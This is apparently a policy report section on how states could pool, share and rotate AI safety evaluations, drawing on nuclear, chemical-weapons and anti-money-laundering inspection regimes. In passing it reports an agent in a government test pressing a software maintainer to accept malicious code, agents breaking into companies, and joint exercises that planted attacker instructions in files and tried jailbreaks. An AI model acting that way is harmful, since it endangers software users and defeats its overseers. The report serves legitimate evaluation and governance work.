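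### What the system costs

In 2015 SciDev.Net reported that the detection system had cost $1 billion and that the organisation's budget was about $130 million. That budget would pay for about 24 of the small AI institutes described earlier, or for the UK AISI one and a half times over.

About $3 million a year went on training, outreach and capacity building, or roughly $16,000 per signatory, which would not pay for one full-time analyst in most countries. The EU adds voluntary contributions, which it says have totalled more than €36 million since 2006. That is less than €2 million a year, and part of it supports the stations and inspection technology.

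Members have since frozen the 2026–27 budget in cash terms, so at 3% annual inflation it would buy about 6% less after two years. The EU shared an advisory group's concern about how this would affect station upkeep. Some members are also behind with their payments, and the EU pressed them again in August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). A country that stops paying can weaken the network without openly refusing to share data.

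### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Shock waves cross borders whether or not the country that caused them agrees. After the explosion at Nyonoksa, Russian stations stopped sending air samples, but the waves had already reached the network. An unreleased AI model sends out no comparable signal. It can be measured only on computers its developer controls, so outsiders learn about it only if the developer lets them in or something goes wrong.

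Outsiders can get some evidence about a model without its developer's consent. When an agent in AISI's July test pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, the maintainer had the messages, regardless of what AISI later published. A company that agents break into has its own logs. But this evidence appears only after an agent has tried to do harm, and it doesn't cover abilities the model hasn't used outside its developer's systems.

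A seismogram also records how the ground moved regardless of what the seismologist hoped to find, whereas the log of an AI test depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. If an institute set its token limit too low and shared every log, a hundred governments could re-analyse them and all miss the danger. Seismologists can re-analyse an old recording with a better method, as Kitov did. Evaluators can re-score an old log, but they need the model itself to learn what it would have done with a higher limit.

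Seismograms are also safe to distribute because they don't reveal how to build a bomb, so the CTBTO can send all its data to every member. AI evaluators, however, would have to remove attack programs and jailbreaks from the logs they share, which would remove some of the most important evidence.

The treaty bans one kind of event, and analysts have more than 2,000 past explosions to compare new data with. AI evaluators have no agreed list of forbidden results and few real disasters to learn from, so two governments could agree on every number in a cyber evaluation and still disagree about whether the model was too dangerous to sell.

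### What AI evaluators could share equally

Equal access is still possible for data that evaluators and developers already hold:

| Data | What other states could check | What to remove first |
|---|---|---|
| Result of every run on every task, with token budget, tools and model version | Averages, error margins, selective reporting | Text of private tasks |
| Full test logs | Marking, refusals, cheating, harmful actions along the way | Attack code, jailbreaks, biological instructions |
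| Incident reports | Whether the developer's account matches the victim's, and how often incidents happen | Unfixed flaws, victims' private data |
| A list of tests begun and finished | Which models nobody has tested, and which results nobody has published | Very little |

The results of each run would be the best data to share first, because they contain almost nothing dangerous and let other states redo the statistics. The signatories of the Paris Call have already promised to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which could include these results.

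Full logs would show how a model succeeded or failed, and they are small enough to share. At roughly four characters a token, a hundred runs of 100 million tokens each come to at most about 40 gigabytes of text, and the CTBTO's network carries more than 30 gigabytes every day. The main work would be removing the dangerous passages and reading the rest. Evaluators could begin with open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which don't require a developer's consent. For closed models, an institute would need the developer's permission, ideally written into its access agreement.

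A shared archive could also screen its data using each state's own criteria, as the CTBTO offers to do. Kenya's central bank, for example, might ask the archive's staff to flag every run in which a model got past step 10 of The Last Ones for less than $50. The staff would search the full logs, so the bank would get its answer without receiving any attack code.

The list of AI tests would work like the CTBTO's reports on its stations. If an institute had to register each test when it began, other governments could see when a result was overdue, even if the institute refused to explain the delay.

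The CTBTO's practice of giving all members data at the same time would be the hardest part to copy. Nobody loses anything when a seismic bulletin is shared this way, but a log that reveals an unfixed flaw in common software is most useful to whoever reads it first. In September, Washington wanted to secure its own systems before its allies got new models. Evaluators could hold back such logs for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, so that software makers could fix the flaws, and then release the logs to all members together, though the government that ran the test would still have seen them first. Scores and most incident reports could go to everyone on the day they were ready.

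## Should states pool their evaluators, and at what level?

An archive of shared results depends on somebody running the tests. Most of the 150 or so governments without an institute will never hire twenty specialists, but many could afford to help fund a shared secretariat. This could be a regional institute set up by neighbours, a club of like-minded states from several continents, or a global secretariat for all UN members.

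### What a share would cost

The Associated Press put the UK AISI's budget at about eight times the American centre's $10 million, or $80 million a year. Mint's figure is nearer $88 million, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at "almost six times" the American funding, or less than $60 million. So $80 million is a reasonable working figure, though it could be a third too high.

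If twenty states equally split the cost of an institute the size of the British one, each would pay $4 million, less than the roughly $5.5 million it would spend on a small national institute. But equal shares are unrealistic for poor countries. Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Call on AI safety, has an economy worth about $7 billion a year. A $4 million fee would take a share of its economy more than 500 times as large as the share it would take of Japan's.

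Contributions by national income would be fairer. Take the eight state signatories of the Paris Call other than Britain, and add Australia, Brazil, Chile, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Rwanda, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea. With rounded figures for gross domestic product in 2024, these twenty economies come to about $24 trillion, and some of their yearly bills would be:

| Country | Equal shares | By income | By income, no state above 10% |
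|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4 million | $13.1 million | $8 million |
| India | $4 million | $12.8 million | $8 million |
| France | $4 million | $10.5 million | $8 million |
| Brazil | $4 million | $7.2 million | $8 million |
| Indonesia | $4 million | $4.6 million | $6.3 million |
| Norway | $4 million | $1.6 million | $2.2 million |
| Kenya | $4 million | $390,000 | $540,000 |
| Sierra Leone | $4 million | $23,000 | $31,000 |

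Kenya would pay less to join the pool than the cost assumed earlier for three people to read other institutes' reports. But the countries whose contributions make the pool affordable need it least. India's share, $12.8 million, could fund two small institutes of its own and is more than five times what the IndiaAI Mission has set aside for safe and trusted AI over five years. Japan, India and France would together pay 45% of the budget, and if Japan left, everyone else's bill would rise by a fifth. A 10% ceiling on each member's share would make the pool less dependent on any one member and cost Kenya only about $150,000 more.

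The cost of running a national evaluator will probably rise. In October Britain promised its institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Jay Obernolte's bill to give the American centre a legal basis provides $20 million, but he told a hearing that the centre needs about $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

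### South-East Asia's network

South-East Asia has made the most progress on a regional plan. On 26 October 2025 the leaders of ASEAN, the region's association of states, adopted a declaration creating the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which is voluntary and non-binding. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists the network's functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research and helping members develop safeguards. The leaders left the network's operating rules and funding model to their ministers, and Malaysia was to draft a proposal.

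Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, expected the ASEAN AI Safety Network's office in Kuala Lumpur to open in early 2026, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*. In January the region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and he confirmed that the secretariat would be based in the city, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). In mid-November it was still unclear whether the office had opened, who worked there or who was paying for it.

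Governments in the region have since talked more about rules and adoption. In September ministers from China and all eleven ASEAN members met in Nanning, where Vietnam proposed joint research on testing and shared methods of assessing risk (VietnamPlus, *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN*, 2026). In November Malaysia called for closer work with China on governance frameworks and safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026). Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, plans to promote wider use of AI, shared tools and easier cross-border data flows (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026).

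The network could afford to test models. A $5.5 million institute would cost each of the eleven members $500,000 if they split the bill equally. If they paid in proportion to national income, Indonesia would owe about $1.9 million and Timor-Leste less than $3,000. Members could hire staff through the Kuala Lumpur office and rent chips in Singapore or Malaysia.

Publishing the results would be harder, because ASEAN decides by consensus and any member could hold up a report. Developers would also hesitate to give the staff access to their models. At least four members, Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam, have signed up to a Chinese-led AI organisation, and the US government would probably object to an American company sharing an unreleased model with an institute they help to run. The network could still test open-weight models and check in the region's languages whether released models refuse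 dangerous requests. Singapore's institute could lead on closed models, since it has already tested one of Google's in a secure enclave.

Africa and Latin America are further behind. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and Latin American ministers have met on AI policy since their first summit in Santiago in 2023, but neither effort is known to have produced a joint testing body. An African institute would also have fewer places to run its tests. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, count about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6% of the American total.

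### How Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Regional bodies can do intrusive work when their members want it strongly enough. In the 1970s and 1980s, Brazil and Argentina each secretly built uranium enrichment plants, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina revealed its programme in 1983 and Brazil followed in 1987. Over the next year the two presidents visited each other's plants. In July 1991 their successors signed an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

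An inspection works like this:

1. The operator of a plant keeps a running account of all its nuclear material.
2. The country's nuclear authority sends the accounts to ABACC.
3. ABACC calls up inspectors from the other country, so Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones.
4. The inspectors count, weigh and measure the material, and check the seals and cameras that earlier visitors left behind.
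5. ABACC compares their findings with the accounts and reports any discrepancy to a four-member commission, to which each government appoints two members.

If Argentina or Brazil seriously breaks the agreement, the other can suspend it and notify the UN. They split the costs equally, although Brazil's economy is more than three times as large, and the top post alternates yearly between an Argentine and a Brazilian. ABACC has only a small permanent staff. Most of its roughly one hundred inspectors work for nuclear bodies at home and serve when it calls them. Many of the UN's inspectors in Iraq were also borrowed, but ABACC has a safeguard against spying that the Iraq inspections lacked, because an Argentine who spied in a Brazilian plant would risk a Brazilian doing the same in Argentina.

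The arrangement also protects secrets. Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, and in 2004 it refused to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) look behind them. The two sides agreed on a procedure that let inspectors track the uranium entering and leaving without seeing the machines' design.

Outsiders accept ABACC's work, but they do not rely on it alone. Under an agreement with Brazil, Argentina and ABACC, the IAEA inspects the same plants and reaches its own conclusions. In 2011 the group of countries that export nuclear technology agreed to treat this system as an interim substitute for the IAEA's tougher inspection rules, the Additional Protocol, when deciding on sensitive sales. Critics object that this lets Brazil and Argentina avoid the Protocol, which neither has accepted.

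Excluded states can't copy ABACC's mutual inspections, because they have no frontier models to open to each other. They could copy its staffing and symmetry. For example, if two rival members distrusted a regional institute's report, each could pick half of the test logs and have its own experts mark them again. ABACC's history also suggests that the politics have to come first, since the presidents visited each other's secret plants before anyone drafted the agency's rules.

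### A club of willing states

States don't need to be neighbours to pool their evaluators. In September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for control of frontier models, and more than 20 countries, including Singapore, backed them, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). The EU also signed the declaration, which asks for binding government oversight in place of self-regulation by companies, but the signatories have not agreed to hire any testers.

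Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, said that, as a start, such countries should agree on how to measure dangerous abilities, when extra safeguards apply and how to report incidents, though they need not regulate AI in the same way. A pooled staff could do the measuring.

The twenty countries in the cost example could run a shared institute with a few rules. Each would pay according to its income, up to the 10% ceiling. A director serving one fixed term would hire on merit, with a limit on staff from any one country. Members would have two weeks to read a draft and could attach a dissent, but none could stop publication. The staff would remove attack code and other hazardous details themselves. Computing would be a modest expense. At the $3 an hour assumed for the small institute, renting 256 chips all year would cost $6.7 million, enough to hold about twelve copies of Kimi K3. Splitting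 the chips between two member countries would stop either host from shutting the work down.

Developers have reasons to prefer one pooled evaluator to twenty separate institutes. They would negotiate one agreement and vet one staff. If each institute had the 2% yearly chance of a serious breach assumed earlier, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 33% across twenty institutes and 2% for a single pooled one, though the pooled one would attract more determined spies. Developers also benefit from skilled testers. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with finding none.

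Washington could still overrule the companies, and an order like June's would shut out all of the club's foreign staff. A club would therefore need the American government to promise not to block testing. Japan, India and France together would have a better chance of getting that promise than Kenya alone.

### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders and the UN Secretary-General, among others, suggested a global agency for AI modelled on the IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops this idea in detail. The agency would set safety standards, monitor developers and spread the benefits of AI, in line with the IAEA's three tasks. It would grow out of the national institutes and their network. Monitoring would start by comparing companies' published promises with independent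 findings, and inspectors would visit data centres only later. Countries without a certified system of regulation would be barred from importing the most advanced chips.

One objection is that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas they did agree about nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA in 1957. Belfield replied that the national institutes' evaluations would provide independent evidence on this. They have provided some, including the British findings on Mythos, but in June 2026 the US government told its own evaluators to stop publishing, so evidence alone has not led governments to agree.

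Another objection is that AI is software, which can't be counted like uranium. Belfield answered that training a frontier model takes enormous and visible data centres. That is a good argument for monitoring who trains large models, but it is less help in checking a risk finding, because that means testing the finished model, which is software on a company's servers.

The IAEA's staffing rules would be easier for a pooled evaluation body to borrow than its powers. The agency has fewer than 300 inspectors. They are international civil servants who answer to the agency and not to their home governments, and new ones train for months. In hiring, its statute puts competence and integrity first, then calls for staff from as many countries as possible. Contracts usually run for three years at first and rarely extend past seven, so most inspectors eventually take their experience home.

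Countries can refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's director general must give the country each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and under the standard agreement the country has 30 days to object. If it does, the agency proposes someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The right is open to abuse. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group working there, and the agency protested but could not reverse the decision.

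A similar rule would improve on what happened to foreign testers in 2026. A developer or its home government could reject a named evaluator on security grounds, but not the whole institution, and the secretariat would publish the number of refusals. An order against all foreigners would then clearly breach the agreement.

Reports on a country's compliance go to the IAEA's Board, where no single country has a veto. In June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and Russia and China among those opposed. The inspectors' report did not depend on the vote, and all the governments had the same findings.

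### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a different global body in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in the city. The founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos (Gokce 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*), as well as Brazil, Serbia and Cuba (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, bringing the total to at least 34 (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*).

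WAICO's aims include safe and ethical AI and wider access to the technology. RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from mostly post-Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. The list does not include testing models. The standards could still matter to evaluators, for example if members agreed on one format for test records, and Chinese support for open models would preserve the easiest way to test models directly. The organisation's voting rules and budget are unclear.

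If WAICO began testing models, members would have to decide whether to trust a body in Shanghai on Chinese models, much as foreign governments now wonder about the American centre's silence on American ones. Countries such as Brazil and Indonesia could belong to both WAICO and a testing club, and compare the two bodies' results on the same open-weight model.

### Three forms compared

The table applies the same five questions to each form, with ASEAN standing for the regional one.

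| | Regional institute | Club of about 20 | Global secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | $5.5 million by income, from eleven members | $80 million by income, with a 10% ceiling | All UN members; the US and China would owe about 42% on the UN's scale |
| Who hires | The secretariat, mostly from the region | A director, on merit, with a limit per country | A director under pressure to balance nationalities |
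| Who can block a report | Any member, by ASEAN custom | Nobody, if the founding agreement rules it out | Depends on the charter; leading powers would want a say |
| Where the computing sits | Singapore or Malaysia | Two member countries | A neutral host; closed models stay with developers |
| Would developers admit its staff | Rarely before release | Possibly, with Washington's promise | Only if Washington and Beijing both agreed |

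The club seems the best place for pooled testing of cyber and biological dangers. It has enough money to hire good people, and it can set its rules without the consent of the governments whose companies it would test. Regional bodies are better placed for language tests, training and work with public models, which cost less and need nobody's permission. A global body could help without employing any testers, by agreeing on standards and giving every member the same data.

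Cai and Guan, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, offer some support for starting small. They think developing countries differ too much in ability and interests to act as one bloc, and expect them to cooperate loosely on particular problems. They also recommend that regions recognise each other's testing tools, which would let an African government use an ASEAN result without paying for the test again.

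### Objections to pooling

The most common complaint is that international bodies are slow. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports that Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, told a conference in Singapore in October that the world could not hand the new reality of cybersecurity to "slow-moving" international institutions. His office had reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from the British institute, so he was not neutral, but his concern was reasonable. The IAEA began work in 1957 but did not settle its standard agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material until the early 1970s. At the rate of progress assumed earlier, the frontier would advance almost threefold while a report spent six months in committee.

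Governments can vote slowly on a shared evaluator's budget and still let its staff publish quickly. The UK AISI released its findings on Mythos within a week because its staff did not need a foreign ministry's approval. At the same conference, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, argued for permanent arrangements because ad hoc ones could not handle incident reports. An institution with a standing contract and trained staff will usually start a test sooner than twenty governments negotiating from scratch.

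Pooling can also lead evaluators to run uncontroversial tests that settle few questions. Twenty governments might easily agree on a test for stereotypes but never on one that embarrasses a company about to build data centres in three of their countries. The pool could let a smaller group of members commission and pay for a test the others don't want, but if this happened too often, the common budget would become a set of separate ones.

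Staff may favor the largest funder even without threats, because they know who pays their salaries. On the UN's current scale, the United States would owe 22% of a global secretariat's $80 million budget and China 20%, together almost $34 million. The secretariat would test models from companies in both countries. The club's 10% ceiling on contributions makes the problem much smaller, and an $8 million reserve would cover a year without its largest contributor. Ceilings do not cover gifts of chips or seconded staff, so the rules should count those as contributions too.

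Rivalry between neighbours is a more serious problem for regional institutes than for a club. ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run jointly by Brazil and Argentina, shows that rivals can work together, but those two countries had already begun to settle their differences and had only each other to satisfy. The eleven ASEAN governments, which have very different relations with Beijing and Washington, would find cooperation harder.

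A pool would also compete with national institutes for people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the American centre struggles to recruit testers because they can earn far more in industry, and suggested bringing them in for "tours of duty". If a secretariat of 100 people took five from each member, Kenya might lose all its specialists. Fixed terms like the IAEA's would send them home with new skills, provided the government had jobs for them.

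ABACC's method would disrupt national institutes less. If 60 experts kept their jobs and spent six weeks a year on the club's tests, they would do about as much work as eight full-time staff. The club would still need a core of permanent staff, but Nairobi would lose each of its experts for only six weeks a year.

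## What is gained by rotating who does the assessing?

A pooled secretariat or one strong institute would still leave a single body judging every model. Rotating the work would stop any one government from controlling it for long. An evaluation contains at least five jobs that could rotate:

- choosing the claim to test and the tasks that test it
- running the tests
- reviewing the results, which includes marking the model's answers and checking the statistics
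- chairing, which means setting the agenda and the deadlines
- publishing, including deciding what to leave out

Choosing the tests probably gives a state the most influence over the finding, while running them takes the most money and skill. Members of the International Network have divided these jobs among themselves since 2024.

### One model, three scores

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first joint test. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks.

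On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore first measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The three teams shared their code and logs and found that their programs used different methods to extract answers from the model's text and different limits on its length. After the correction, Singapore measured 96.2%.

The gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, had no such fix. The model scored 73.3% in Britain's test, 77.5% in Singapore's and 82.7% in the American one. The American score was higher because the Americans had spent more time on their instructions and had the model reason before answering. Only the Americans ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English, and the members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

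### Ten languages and human markers

The second exercise followed that advice. Singapore led it, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Japan and Britain as joint leads. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on about 700 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The institutes translated the prompts from English into nine languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi.

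Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated one language each. A third AI model marked every answer, then people from the participating institutes re-marked the answers in their own languages. They judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

Human and automated markers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. The rate was between 6% and 9% for French, Farsi and Korean, and 5% or below for the other four languages, including Kiswahili. The most common disagreement occurred when the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the automated marker passed the answer because of the warning.

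### Testing agents

In July 2025 the Network published a third exercise, on AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led the first, in which two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. Others were harmless but gave the agent a chance to leak private information, or hid an attacker's instructions in a file it had to read. One agent behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%, though some of the failures were technical.

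Agents were harder to mark than chatbots. On 156 tasks, one automated marker disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The automated markers usually erred by being too lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) now tells evaluators to check automated marks against human ones on a representative sample.

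Britain led the second strand, on cyber attacks. The UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking tasks, ten times each, and then varied one setting at a time. Budgets above a million tokens barely raised the scores. This was true of those models, but applying it to Claude Mythos a year later would have been misleading, since The Last Ones takes far larger budgets.

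The closest precedent for assessment by a second, independent institute came in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) reports that the Singaporean and South Korean institutes agreed on 12 office tasks and how to mark them, then each built its own test system. None of the three agents tested completed every task both correctly and safely. But the institutes reviewed the results together, so neither checked the other's work blind.

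| Exercise | Led by | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | US, Britain, Singapore | The same three | One open | Maths, reading, 14 languages |
| Multilingual, 2025 | Singapore, with Japan and Britain | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Two open | Safeguards in ten languages |
| Agents: fraud and leaks, 2025 | Singapore | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | One open, one closed | 156 tasks in nine languages |
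| Agents: cyber, 2025 | Britain | Britain, EU, Australia | Two open | 119 hacking tasks |
| Data leaks, 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Both | Three agents | 12 office tasks |

### What the smaller members did

In the multilingual exercise, Kenya translated prompts into Kiswahili, marked the answers and found that the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. For the agent exercise, it wrote ten fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, with the simulated tools the agent needed. Most of the other tasks came from public datasets. Kenya also helped Canada and South Korea analyse the cyber results, although none of the three ran the main cyber tests. The same four Kenyans appear to have worked on both exercises, judging by the lists of contributors.

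A team of about four can review results in its own language and write tasks about local crimes. This work matters because the automated markers made their worst errors in languages that few people in the leading powers' laboratories speak. India is not a member of the Network, so other countries' institutes had to mark the Hindi and Telugu results.

Local markers also notice when a test is badly chosen. Canada's team judged Cantonese answers from the position of Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada, and some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so under Canadian law.

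### Why the choice of open models matters

Nearly all the models the Network named or described were open-weight, so members didn't need a developer's consent and could compare logs freely. They found the faults in the pilot by comparing logs. Outsiders can also repeat much of the work because most of the benchmarks are public.

But the exercises show little about whether a developer would give several institutes access to an unreleased model, or how the institutes would protect what they found. The models tested were also well below the danger levels that worry governments. The multilingual report does not identify which model did worse, so it cannot help a ministry choose between the two. The Network has been building shared methods but has not yet issued a joint risk finding.

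### Who runs the Network

The Network has changed chairs, but not on a schedule. The American institute became the first chair in November 2024, according to NIST. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left after President Trump took office. In July 2025, members meeting in Vancouver elected Oliver Ilott, then head of the UK AISI, to fill the vacancy, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources did not list Kenya among the attendees, so the Network's only African member may have had no part in the choice.

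In December 2025 the members met again in San Diego, with the American centre as host. They dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name, and Britain became Network Coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the role as one for 2026, and it is unclear who comes next. The coordinator organises the drafting of guidance and has no power over anyone's access to models. The Americans remain members, and in February 2026 NIST said its centre would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

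### How chemists qualify to test for weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a stricter system. When its inspectors collect soil, blood or wreckage, they send it to designated laboratories in member states. According to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory needs outside accreditation, has to take part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests, and has to earn three As, or two As and a B, in its last three. It then has to take a test at least once a year to keep its designation. Scientists at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, have 15 days from opening the samples to report their results, according to Dstl's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

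In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, and four of the laboratories were suspended. American, Russian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories all take the same tests. The OPCW publishes every laboratory's grades, and only four laboratories did not meet the rule, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania.

The jobs within each test also rotate among laboratories. Porton Down prepared the samples for the 56th test, and a Brazilian army laboratory evaluated the results of the 27 participants (OPCW, 2025). In a recent test on biomedical samples, a French laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Dutch laboratory helped evaluate the answers (OPCW, 2025).

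For real cases, the inspectors split each sample, and at least two designated laboratories analyse it in parallel. The laboratories also receive control samples whose contents the OPCW knows. These control samples caused a dispute in 2018, after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a Swiss laboratory had found traces linked to a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW replied that its own staff had put that substance in a control sample. A result quoted out of context can mislead the public even when the laboratory made no mistakes. The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories work on which case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*.

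Any member state's laboratory can apply to join the OPCW's list of designated laboratories, but none of the 24 countries represented is African, almost three decades after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The OPCW tries to widen the list by pairing weaker laboratories with stronger ones and exchanging staff between them. A list of qualified AI evaluators would have the same bias at first.

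### How countries assess each other's banking rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its roughly 40 members assess one another in turn. Each team includes specialists in law, banking supervision and police work from several countries, supported by FATF staff. The team studies the country's laws, spends about two weeks there interviewing officials and banks, and rates it using a common handbook. The country receives 40 ratings for its rules and 11 for how well they work in practice. Reviewers from outside the team compare these ratings with those other countries received. All the members then debate the draft report before the FATF publishes it.

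Members have a reason to assess each other leniently, because an assessor may be assessed the following year and a bad report can scare off foreign banks. The handbook, the outside reviewers and the open debate make leniency harder. In 2016 the assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for tracking who really owns its companies, both for its laws and for its practice.

### A rota for one model

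An AI rota could take its entrance test from the chemists and its outside reviewers from the FATF. For one American model, it might work like this:

1. **Qualifying.** Three times a year, one institute secretly trains an extra ability into an open-weight model, such as a particular hacking technique. Candidates have 15 working days to find it, and a different institute marks their reports. Those that pass two of their last three tests go on the list, and everyone's grades are public.
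2. **Leading.** The next institute in a fixed order becomes the lead. It states the claim and publishes the headline measure, the number of runs and the token budget before starting.
3. **Second institute.** The secretariat draws another name from the list by lot, in front of witnesses from two other members, and keeps it secret until both teams have finished. The second institute knows the claim, but not the lead's methods or results. Both run one shared task and add others of their own.
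4. **Control.** Each team also tests, under a code name, a model whose abilities the secretariat already knows. If a team misses them, its report of no danger does not count.
5. **Home-state bar.** Nobody from the developer's home state can fill either place. The American centre can still test the model and publish, but its result is not one of the two.
6. **Review.** A third member, which need not be on the list, marks a sample of the logs by hand.
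7. **Publication.** Both teams hand sealed reports to the secretariat on the same day, and it releases them together within a week.

Two people could share the chair, one from a richer country and one from a poorer one, as on the UN's climate panel. The OPCW's timetable for qualifying laboratories would be too slow. It runs two tests a year, so a new laboratory needs at least a year to pass the required three. By then, at the doubling rate assumed earlier, AI models could complete tasks eight times as long.

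If all nine Network members other than the United States qualified and Britain led, Kenya would have a one-in-eight chance of being drawn as the second institute. Over six such models a year, its chance of being drawn at least once would be about 55%. For each draw, there would also be a one-in-four chance that the second institute was Australian or Canadian, from the same intelligence partnership as Britain and the United States. A government that distrusts Washington would want a further rule that the two institutes can't both come from that partnership.

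The home-state bar alone would let the American centre assess Chinese models, which Beijing would probably reject. Barring both leading powers from the two places for every model would be simpler and easier to defend.

### When the two institutes disagree

Some gaps between the two teams' scores will be due to chance, because results from a small number of runs vary a lot. The lead should state in advance how large a gap counts as a disagreement. If the gap is that large, the teams get ten working days to exchange code and logs, as the three institutes did in the pilot. The secretariat then publishes the original scores, any corrected scores and the reasons for any changes. Without the original scores, readers could not tell an honest correction from one made under pressure to agree.

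If the two institutes' results still differ, the secretariat publishes both reports with a list of the differences in prompts, tools and budgets. For claims about what a model can do, governments should normally act on the higher score, because the lower one may only reflect poor elicitation. Similarly, when judging safeguards, one working jailbreak outweighs many failed attempts. This reasoning doesn't settle claims about tendencies, such as whether a model deceives its operators, so for those the secretariat would have to draw a third institute.

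This rule makes it harder to get a reassuring result through bribery or favours. A lenient institute can't hide a danger if the other one finds it, so anyone seeking such a result would have to win over both without knowing who the second was. Exaggerating a danger is easier, since a single hostile institute could try to raise the alarm. But it would have to produce the log of a successful attack that the other team could repeat.

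### What rotation costs

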